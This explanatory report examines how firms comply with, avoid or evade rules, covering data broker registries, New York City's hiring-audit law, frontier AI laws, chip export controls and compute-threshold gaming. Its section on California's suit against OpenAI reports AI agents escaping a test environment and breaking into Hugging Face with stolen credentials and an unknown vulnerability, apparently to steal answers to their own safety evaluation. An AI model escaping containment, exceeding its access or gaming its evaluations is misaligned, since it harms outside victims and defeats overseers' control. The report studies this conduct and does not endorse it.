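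**Table 15. Brokers that had registered in another state but not in this one**

| State | First year of registrations in the data | Brokers missing | Share of the 750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2019 | 291 | 39% |
| Vermont | 2019 | 309 | 41% |
| Oregon | 2024 | 475 | 63% |
| Texas | 2024 | 524 | 70% |

Many of these companies may have done nothing wrong. The states define a data broker differently, and a company that sells only Texans' data doesn't have to register in California. Others may have registered in Vermont in 2020 and since left the business. Such companies make the gaps in Texas and Oregon look larger, because those states had no registers in 2020.

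The method can also understate noncompliance because it misses brokers that have never registered anywhere, including the most determined evaders. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse presented the gaps as leads for the authorities to investigate.

California has since stepped up enforcement. Under its Delete Act, data brokers must register by 31 January each year or face a fine of $200 a day. The state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, began searching for unregistered brokers in October 2024 and had brought nine cases for failure to register by January 2026, according to Loeb & Loeb's *CPPA Acts to Enforce Against Data Brokers' Failure to Register* (2026). The agency also set up a dedicated strike force in November 2025.

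Wyrick Robbins' *CalPrivacy’s Latest Data Broker Crackdown* reports that the agency fined Datamasters, a small seller of marketing lists, $45,000 and the financial data company S&P Global $62,600. S&P Global apparently missed the deadline because of an administrative error, so its case was noncompliance but not evasion.

These penalties give an idea of when a broker would gain by staying off the register. WilmerHale's *California Data Broker Updates* (2026) reports that the registration fee rose from $6,000 to $9,500 in August 2026. A broker that stays unregistered for a year and gets caught owes $73,000 in fines as well as the unpaid fee. At the new fee, and ignoring all other costs, hiding is cheaper if

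9,500 > probability of being caught × (73,000 + 9,500)

which is true when the probability is below about 12%. At the old fee, the cutoff was about 8%. Nine cases amount to only 3% of the 291 brokers missing from California's register, though many of the 291 may be exempt and the nine may include brokers that no state had listed.

California's register grew by nearly 100 between early April and June 2025, to 522. The search for unregistered brokers may have prompted some of these registrations. But the increase came soon after the annual deadline, when late registrations would arrive anyway, and there is no comparison with a state that left its enforcement unchanged.

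California's platform for sending one deletion request to every registered broker has been fully operational since 1 August 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. A broker that registers now also risks losing part of the data it sells, so it has more to gain by staying off the list than it did in 2025. Later in August, CalPrivacy ordered the broker LocateSmarter to pay $116,490, according to Rutan & Tucker's *California Data Broker Developments*.

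A complete register can still be inaccurate. In *Enforcement Advisory Targets Incorrect Information in Data Broker Registration* (2026), CalPrivacy warns that brokers also face a fine for each day their entry contains false information, and says it has already brought several cases over such errors.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion have had to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

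The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 40% ÷ 50% = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer complies by publishing the ratio, however low it is.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for audit reports and notices to applicants on the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. They searched as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each site, and found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (5%) had posted an audit report and 12 (4%) a notice.

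The students probably missed some documents. Follow-up emails to employers turned up two more audits, and the students could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. Still, few applicants will find a document that trained investigators can't find in half an hour.

These figures do not mean that 95% of employers broke the law, because the law applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides other evidence, including a manager's judgment. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit, because their managers give the score different weight. Outsiders can't observe that weight, and employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

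An employer may therefore have no published audit because it uses no such tool, doesn't know about the law, has decided that its tool is exempt, is still looking for an auditor, or is keeping its audit secret. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply but can't calculate a noncompliance rate, because they don't know how many employers the law covers. Of the 26 employers that answered the team's emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

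Some employers appear to have turned to lawful avoidance. One told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also found employers that had stopped using the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that an employer can also keep using a tool without being covered by the law if its managers have the main say. If those managers approve nearly all of the tool's recommendations, this is closer to avoision.

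The audits that employers published were suspiciously favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fell below that level, and some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A poor result could help an applicant win a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost the employer far more than the city's fines. An employer with a bad audit may therefore find it safer to break the publication rule. Job applicants then see mostly good results, even if every published number is accurate.

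More audits had appeared by November 2024, but they remained rare. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits in 44 reports after hundreds of hours of searching. It found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, more than 98% of which use software to manage job applications. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap between the two figures does not measure violations. Many audits also lacked data on the sex or ethnicity of some applicants, and the researchers showed that including those applicants could often have pushed a ratio below 0.8.

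In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law in the first two years. The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its helpline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in the 32 published bias audits it reviewed, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same 32.

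The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", and the city agreed to most of the recommended changes, including better handling of complaints, interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. The interviews and demonstrations could help the city determine whether the law covers an employer's tool. Neither review of published audits could show this for employers that had posted nothing.

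## How AI companies have behaved under AI rules so far

As with New York City's hiring law, outsiders can easily check whether an AI developer has published a required document but can rarely check whether it is accurate. The record under the frontier AI laws therefore consists mostly of documents, allegations and replies. As of early December 2026, neither California nor the European Commission had announced a fine against a developer under these laws. US export controls on AI chips have a longer record, which includes guilty pleas.

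### Frameworks published under SB 53

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected and dated every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks. xAI published its document on 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft revised their existing frameworks between February and April 2026, and OpenAI published a new Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May.

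OpenAI's later date doesn't show that it broke the law from January to May, because it already had a safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Both OpenAI and its critics relied on that document in a dispute in February.

Anthropic has one document for complying with SB 53 and another, the older and more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy, that it treats as voluntary. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, calls the legal document "significantly thinner" because it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praises it for leaving developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures. Keeping two documents is lawful, but if Gallagher is right about their contents, it comes close to avoision, because Anthropic could comply fully with the law while its most demanding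 promises remained voluntary.

### Alleged violations

The Midas Project compares what developers release with what they promise in their frameworks. It has accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 and Google of failing to follow its own framework.

**Table 16. Allegations by the Midas Project in 2026**

| Release | Allegation | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | Lacked safeguards that the framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk | The wording was "ambiguous", and the safeguards apply only if the model can also work independently for long periods |
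| Google's updated Deep Think (February) | No new published risk evaluation, despite a large jump in performance | Evaluations of the underlying model applied; Google later said it had also run more |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra (June to September) | No risk tiers, which the May framework promised | "Confident" that it complies |

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company judged the model incapable of long-range autonomy but said it had no definitive test for that ability. OpenAI had thus written the rule, interpreted it and chosen the test that decided whether it applied. The company claimed the rule's wording was ambiguous, but some outside safety researchers disagreed.

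Google's Deep Think scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, while the model Google said it ran on scored 31.1%. A week later, Google released a new model with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, but Google has not confirmed this.

The missing risk tiers are easier to check. OpenAI said in its May framework that it would place each new model in one of three tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) found no tiers in the reports that accompanied the three releases. OpenAI did publish assessments under its Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework does not assess loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, so the omission is better evidence about its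 disclosure than about its testing.

None of these allegations had led to a publicly announced penalty by early December. In February, the California attorney general's office declined to say whether it was investigating, so the lack of an announcement doesn't mean the office had cleared OpenAI.

SB 53 has no systematic check on compliance. It relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, as ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out. Large developers must send the state quarterly reports on catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but the reports are confidential.

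*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that a developer could understate the risks of its internal deployments if no outsider can check its claims. The paper still considers the incentive to mislead weak, because a false statement leaves a written record that others can later use against the company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also accepted some outside scrutiny, each giving METR, an evaluation group, access to their most capable internal models for a risk report in 2026.

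### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and acknowledged that its agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. In a multistate letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their own safety evaluation.

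California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI:

- deliberately left safeguards off experimental models that it knew to be dangerous, and tested them in a flawed environment;
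- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped;
- misled the public by promising secure testing and constant oversight;
- refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

The state also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims.

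OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and will keep sharing information with the attorney general. Other evidence partly supports Pusateri's point. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test. Anthropic has also disclosed that its models took unintended actions on real websites. Similar problems at other labs do not settle whether OpenAI withheld information about its own incidents.

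The state brought the case under older laws. The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, and neither that page nor the opening allegations mention SB 53. The new law could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other statutes. The state accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 forbids.

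One possible reason for using older law is that SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that hurt nobody may therefore not have triggered the 15-day reporting duty, unless it fit another category in the law. Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

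The older laws also offer broader remedies. SB 53 provides for fines, while under the older laws the state is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct and give up profits from the practices at issue. The Unfair Competition Law caps fines at $2,500 per violation, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), but a court can count a very large number of violations. The expected penalty for unsafe conduct in California may therefore be much higher than SB 53's $1 million cap suggests.

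The same paper also argues that developers may rationally ignore a weakly enforced transparency law if disclosing their training data would expose them to larger copyright or privacy claims. Employers in New York City faced a similar choice when their bias audits were unfavourable. OpenAI's alleged reluctance to describe its incidents would fit this pattern, although companies facing lawsuits usually limit what they hand over anyway.

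Private groups, which can't sue for penalties under SB 53, are also using the Unfair Competition Law. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies over similar incidents (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

### Who signed the EU's code of practice

In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the others have to show compliance another way.

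Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

Meta broke no rule by refusing to sign the voluntary code, and it still published a longer safety framework in April 2026. Signing does not prove compliance either. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so signatories' conduct before then shows how they behave when they face little risk of a penalty.

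The agent incidents may bring the first enforcement cases. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the incidents could fall outside the act even if the companies were careless.

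### AI products withheld from Europe

Several companies have delayed AI products in the EU or withheld them altogether.

**Table 17. AI products that companies delayed or withheld in the EU**

| Product | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, about four months after its American launch | Ireland's data protection regulator said it had not received enough information |
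| Meta's AI assistant | Meta paused the launch in June 2024; a text-only version arrived in March 2025 | The Irish regulator asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' posts |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | The licence for the 2024 models excluded companies and individuals based in the EU | An "unpredictable" regulatory environment |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after its American launch | Uncertainty about the EU's competition rules for large platforms |

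When the companies named a field of law as a reason, it was data protection or competition. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, after all four decisions. The cases show that companies will delay a product when European rules seem costly or unclear, but they don't measure the effect of frontier AI regulation.

The stated reasons may also be unreliable, because a company that blames regulation for a delay may be lobbying against it, just as banks have a reason to exaggerate their compliance costs in surveys. Three of the four products were delayed rather than withheld permanently.

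### Chips designed to fit under export limits

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The first rule required a licence for a chip that moved data to other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and also scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance:

processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

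Nvidia needed a licence to sell its A100 chip to China because the chip carries out 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and transfers 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but transferred only 400 gigabytes a second, so it didn't need a licence. Nvidia later sold a version of its faster H100, called the H800, that also had a reduced transfer rate. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

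In October 2023, the US Commerce Department dropped the transfer-rate condition, which brought the A800 and H800 under the rule. It also added limits based on a chip's performance per square millimetre. Nvidia responded with new chips below the new limits.

**Table 18. Nvidia chips for China and the limits they stayed below**

| Chip | Limit | Chip's figure |
|---|---|---|
| A800 (2022) | Transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second | 400 |
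| H20 (2024) | Processing performance of 2,400 for a chip of its density | 2,368 |
| RTX 4090 D, a gaming chip (2023) | Processing performance of 4,800 | About 4,700 |

This was lawful threshold gaming, and far more precise than the bunching of companies below a public float of $75 million.

The H20 also shows how a firm can improve a feature that a limit doesn't cover. Its processing performance was about 85% below the H100's, but it could read its memory about 20% faster. Memory speed matters a lot when a company runs a finished model for its customers. The limit made the H20 much less useful for training models than for running them.

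The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off, she would restrict it the very next day. But the government did not tell Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence until April 2025, which led Nvidia to take a charge of about $4.5 billion. The government then relaxed its position, agreeing in July 2025 to license the H20 and announcing in December that it would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved customers. Nvidia could lawfully sell the A800 and H800 for less than a year before the next restriction, and the H20 for more than a year.

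### Smuggling and computing abroad

Other sellers broke the law. In October 2025, the Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the US Justice Department, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. In November 2025, prosecutors charged four other people, alleging that they had sent chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

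Prosecutions can't show how common smuggling is, because they include only people who were caught. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. That range is too wide to show whether evasion rose or fell when the government tightened the rules.

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them by renting time on computers in other countries. The 2023 rule required licences for chip sales to the foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China, but renting remote access to a chip is not itself an export. In May 2025, the Commerce Department issued guidance that a licence might be needed if the provider knew the customer would train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial rental remained a lawful way to avoid the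 restrictions, and the American company's records can still show full compliance.

In June 2026, the US government also applied export controls to an AI model. The Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

### How companies scored on voluntary commitments

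Before the frontier AI laws, governments relied on voluntary promises from companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on the pledges they made to the Biden administration starting in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of an industry body for frontier developers all scored at least 60%.

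The study could score only public information, so a company that kept a promise but didn't disclose it would lose points. Many of the pledges were also too vague to test, and the government had not set up a way to monitor them.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 12 of the 20 had done so by December 2025. The other eight faced no penalty.

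xAI published a full framework six months after its own deadline. According to Gallagher, the framework barred the release of a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later xAI model scored 49%. One result just under a limit can't establish threshold gaming, but xAI had set the limit, chosen the test and reported the score. As Zhu's records show, it replaced the limit with a qualitative criterion in June 2026.

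The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence up to early June 2026. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral received failing grades. Mistral came last even though it is based in the EU, which has the strictest frontier AI law of the jurisdictions considered here. Its rank is weak evidence of the law's effect, because the Commission could not yet impose fines and Mistral differs from the American companies in size and resources. The grades also depend on how the experts weighed the evidence, and only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey.

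### What so short a record can show

Most large developers have published frameworks under SB 53, but the law may not have caused this, since all twelve companies in METR's count had frameworks before it took effect. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the more demanding ones failed. Compliance with a law that requires roughly what companies already do is weak evidence of how they would respond to a stricter one.

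Researchers also lack a control group, because nearly all the large American developers serve customers in California and are covered by the law. They can compare the same companies before and after January 2026, but the samples are small. Zhu found that companies left about 60% of the significant changes to their frameworks unexplained before the law took effect and 67% afterwards. The first figure comes from only three revisions and the second from five, so the difference could easily reflect which companies revised their frameworks in each period.

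With so few firms, even perfect inspections would leave a lot of uncertainty about how likely developers are to break the law. Suppose auditors examined six developers for a year and found that all had complied. If each developer had an independent 39% chance of breaking the law that year, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding no violations (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). The real record is weaker evidence than this, since nobody has inspected all the developers.

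The record is short, but the chip controls provide the best evidence of how companies can respond to AI rules. Nvidia changed the specification that the government had chosen to limit, and did so again when the limit changed. Chips with these unusual specifications appeared only after the rules did, so there is little doubt that the rules caused the change. However, this evidence comes mainly from one company selling hardware, so it can't show how often AI developers would do the same with training compute.

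The Midas Project found the alleged framework violations in public documents, and OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face. Neither route would reveal conduct that leaves no public trace and harms no outsider able to detect it, so the number of known cases is a minimum.

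## What the evidence predicts for compute thresholds

Firms bunch below a threshold when crossing it brings costly duties, they can precisely control the measured quantity, and they lose little by staying below. AI developers control their training compute, so the amount of bunching depends on how much the duties cost and how much capability a developer gives up to avoid them.

### How much a developer has to cut

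Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 200 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Cutting the data by about 17%, to 166 trillion tokens, brings the total just under 10^26. A developer that planned to use 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have to cut its compute by 80% to reach 10^26.

The 80% cut sets a developer back far more than the 17% cut. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by two thirds each year, the developer that cut 17% could make up the loss in about two months (ln 1.2 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.17 years), while the one that cut 80% would need about a year and a half. The difference is even larger under the formula that Ewens and colleagues applied to public companies, which makes the loss from the 80% cut 96 times as large. Developers should therefore game the threshold mainly when their plans put them slightly above it.

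The state laws count later training toward the threshold, so a developer that stops at 9.96 × 10^25 can do almost no further training without crossing it. If later training will add 20%, the original run has to stop at about 8.3 × 10^25 to stay below the threshold. Some developers may also leave a safety margin, so any bunching could be less tight than it was for Nvidia's export chips.

### Whether duties attach to the model or the developer

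The EU's duties apply to each model separately. A provider with three models above 10^25 FLOP can still gain by keeping a fourth below, because it then has one fewer model to evaluate and report to the Commission. The gain isn't certain, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as subject to the same duties.

The American states attach many of their duties to the developer. In California, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP or started to, according to National Law Review. On that wording, a developer that has crossed the threshold once remains a frontier developer even if its next model stays below it. It would escape only the duties tied to individual models, such as the transparency report California requires for each new frontier model.

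A company that has never crossed the threshold has more to gain by staying below it, but mainly if its revenue is above $500 million, because smaller developers do not face the main civil penalties. The strongest reason to stay below 10^26 therefore applies to the few companies with high revenue and no frontier model yet, such as an established software firm building its first large model.

More developers are probably tempted to evade the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP than a threshold of 10^26. Many more companies can afford that much compute, the EU's duties apply regardless of the provider's revenue, and even a small provider can be fined up to €15 million.

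### What counts towards the total

A developer can also get under a line by leaving work out of the count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, describe what a narrow count could omit:

- operations that the chips carry out but the final model did not strictly need, such as multiplications by zero;
- work outside the final training run, such as generating data or training a "teacher" model for another model to imitate;
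- versions that the developer trained and then discarded.

Suppose a project uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train the final model, 3 × 10^25 on a teacher model, 2 × 10^25 on synthetic data (training data that another model writes) and 2 × 10^25 on discarded versions. The total is 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, but a narrow count that includes only the final model gives 9 × 10^25. Casper and colleagues cite the real example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Its developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, but that figure left out the teacher model.

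The laws leave developers some discretion over which compute to count. The state definitions do not mention teacher models, synthetic data or discarded versions, but a recital in the EU Act, which guides how courts and regulators read the Act, includes synthetic data. Merged models, which combine the parameters of existing ones, raise a similar problem. If a developer merges two models that each took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the result exceeds 10^26 only if the compute for both is counted.

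Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimated how much training compute several techniques can save. They wrote about the EU Act and an American executive order that President Trump has since revoked.

**Table 19. Techniques that give more capability for the same counted compute**

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
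| Fine-tuning (further training on selected data) | Improves performance by about 2% once it reaches 14.4% of the original compute | Count it if it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Reusing a model, for example by distillation | Cuts training compute by up to about 90% | Allow for a saving of up to tenfold when applying the threshold |
| Expanding a trained model into a larger one | Cuts training compute by 20% to 76% | Adjust the total for the saving |
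| Using more compute each time the model answers | 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer cuts training compute by about 99% | Take this compute into account |

These savings weaken the prediction that only developers near the threshold will game it. A tenfold saving from reusing a model would bring the developer that planned 5 × 10^26 FLOP down to 5 × 10^25 with no loss of capability. Expansion could bring plans of up to about 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP below the threshold. Using more compute to generate answers is less attractive for a popular product, because the developer pays for the extra compute with every answer. These estimates are all rough, and Pistillo and Villalobos note that they come from experiments designed for other purposes.

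The proposed fix for fine-tuning would create another, smaller threshold. A developer with a model trained on 9 × 10^25 FLOP could add 14% more compute and reach 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP without having to count the addition. The state laws avoid this problem by counting all later training by the same developer.

By contrast, New York removed distilled models from its definition in March 2026. A company that distils its own frontier model is still a frontier developer because it trained the teacher, but one that distils another company's model could fall outside the law, even if the two models have similar abilities.

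Casper and colleagues propose counting all the compute a developer uses on a project, including purchases and work by partners. They would exempt open models and data that others have released for free. They suggest that regulators might still count anything the developer itself released in, for example, the previous six months, so that it can't publish a half-finished model and then claim the exemption. They would also exempt work that only reduces risks to society, so that safety testing doesn't push a model over the threshold.

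These exemptions require judgment. A developer might label ordinary training as safety work, so Casper and colleagues would require an auditable, itemised report that justifies each exemption. This may be their most useful proposal, because an auditor with itemised figures can recalculate the total under any definition. They also suggest separate triggers for compute and cost, since a developer can lower one by raising the other. For example, paying people to write training data avoids the compute needed to generate it with a model, but costs more.

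Developers prefer a narrower count. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended leaving out discarded versions and recomputed operations. One practical argument for this is that research at a large laboratory feeds into many models, so any division of it among them is partly arbitrary.

### Drift below the threshold

Models can also fall below a threshold because developers have learned to train them more efficiently. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, many took considerably fewer, and the totals include reinforcement learning and other later training.

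Anthropic has not said which of its models are above the line. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov guesses that its largest models are above it and several Opus models are below. He also reasons that if Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and newer methods are about three times as efficient, Anthropic could now train an equally capable model with about 10^26. These are an outsider's estimates, but they show how a model well above the line could have an equally capable successor at or below it within a year or so.

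A fixed threshold therefore exempts more capable models each year. If efficiency triples annually, a model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP three years from now will be as capable as one that would take about 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP today. The law would cover a shrinking share of dangerous models even if every developer complied and none tried to avoid it.

Models may keep crossing compute thresholds even as training becomes more efficient, because developers can use the savings to build more capable models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that about 30 public models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two exceeded 10^26. They forecast 165 models above 10^25 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148) by the end of 2028.

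They started with the total computing power available for AI, which they assumed would grow about fourfold a year. They assumed developers would use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute between large and small models in roughly the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023.

Kaplan's disclosure is a reason to expect a lower number than the forecast, but it doesn't refute the forecast, which covers all developers and runs for another two years. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026). Kumar and Manning's starting counts rely on outsiders' estimates, so they may be too high. But their data miss many smaller models, which biases the forecast downwards, especially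 at the lower threshold.

The forecast could also be accurate even if the threshold became a worse guide to danger. Kumar and Manning counted models by compute, so 81 models might exceed 10^26 FLOP while dozens of equally capable ones stayed below it. They also caution that their totals are not counts of legally covered models. For example, some models will never reach the European or American market, and the rules may discourage companies from releasing models above the threshold.

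### How to tell gaming from drift

Gaming and drift both put capable models below the line, but they should leave different traces.

**Table 20. Evidence that would separate gaming from drift**

| Evidence | Gaming | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of models by training compute | Too many models just below the line and too few just above | No excess at the line |
| Timing | Changes when legislators announce or amend a threshold | Changes when developers adopt better training methods |
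| Compute outside the counted run | Rises as the counted run shrinks | Has no particular connection to the line |
| Models far from the line | Little change | Also need less compute for the same capability |
| Internal plans | Staff shrink a planned run to fit under the line | Staff choose the smaller run to save money or time |

What Anthropic has disclosed looks more like drift than evasion. A developer that wanted only to escape the law would have little reason to go far below 10^26. 自由時報 reports that the company also proposed in June 2026 to lower the threshold for large developers to a tenth of its current level. That would make little sense if it wanted to keep its models exempt, although a lower threshold could also burden smaller competitors. Compute figures for each model, with dates and internal plans, would be much stronger evidence than either point.

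The public can't run most of these tests yet. None of the state laws requires developers to publish their training compute, and a company that decides it is below the threshold doesn't have to file anything. New York City's hiring law had a similar problem because researchers couldn't tell exempt employers from those breaking the law.

Even with complete data, the number of models would be small. Suppose 40 models were trained with between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About four should fall between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26, just below the threshold. Eight or more would fall there by chance about 4% of the time, so the number would have to double before anyone could be reasonably confident of bunching. Records of individual training runs may therefore be more informative than the distribution.

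Two recent proposals would create such records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log all their computing by workload, model and chip type. They consider the basic version too easy to manipulate but estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that accuracy held for a single training run, an auditor could detect an understatement of 17% but might miss one of 3%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how labs allocate their compute and letting outside evaluators check the figures. Company-wide totals would help show whether developers were moving work out of the counted run, but only a breakdown by model could show how close each model came to the threshold.

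### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds treat compute as a proxy for danger. Heim and Koessler, cited by Casper and colleagues, argue that compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. A threshold also spares small developers the cost of proving that their models are harmless.

These advantages matter to legislators. The California Department of Technology's *transparency in frontier ai act* page lists criteria for reviewing the state's definitions, including how simple the test is and whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them. Compute does well on both. It does less well on another criterion, whether outsiders can verify it, as long as developers keep their records private.

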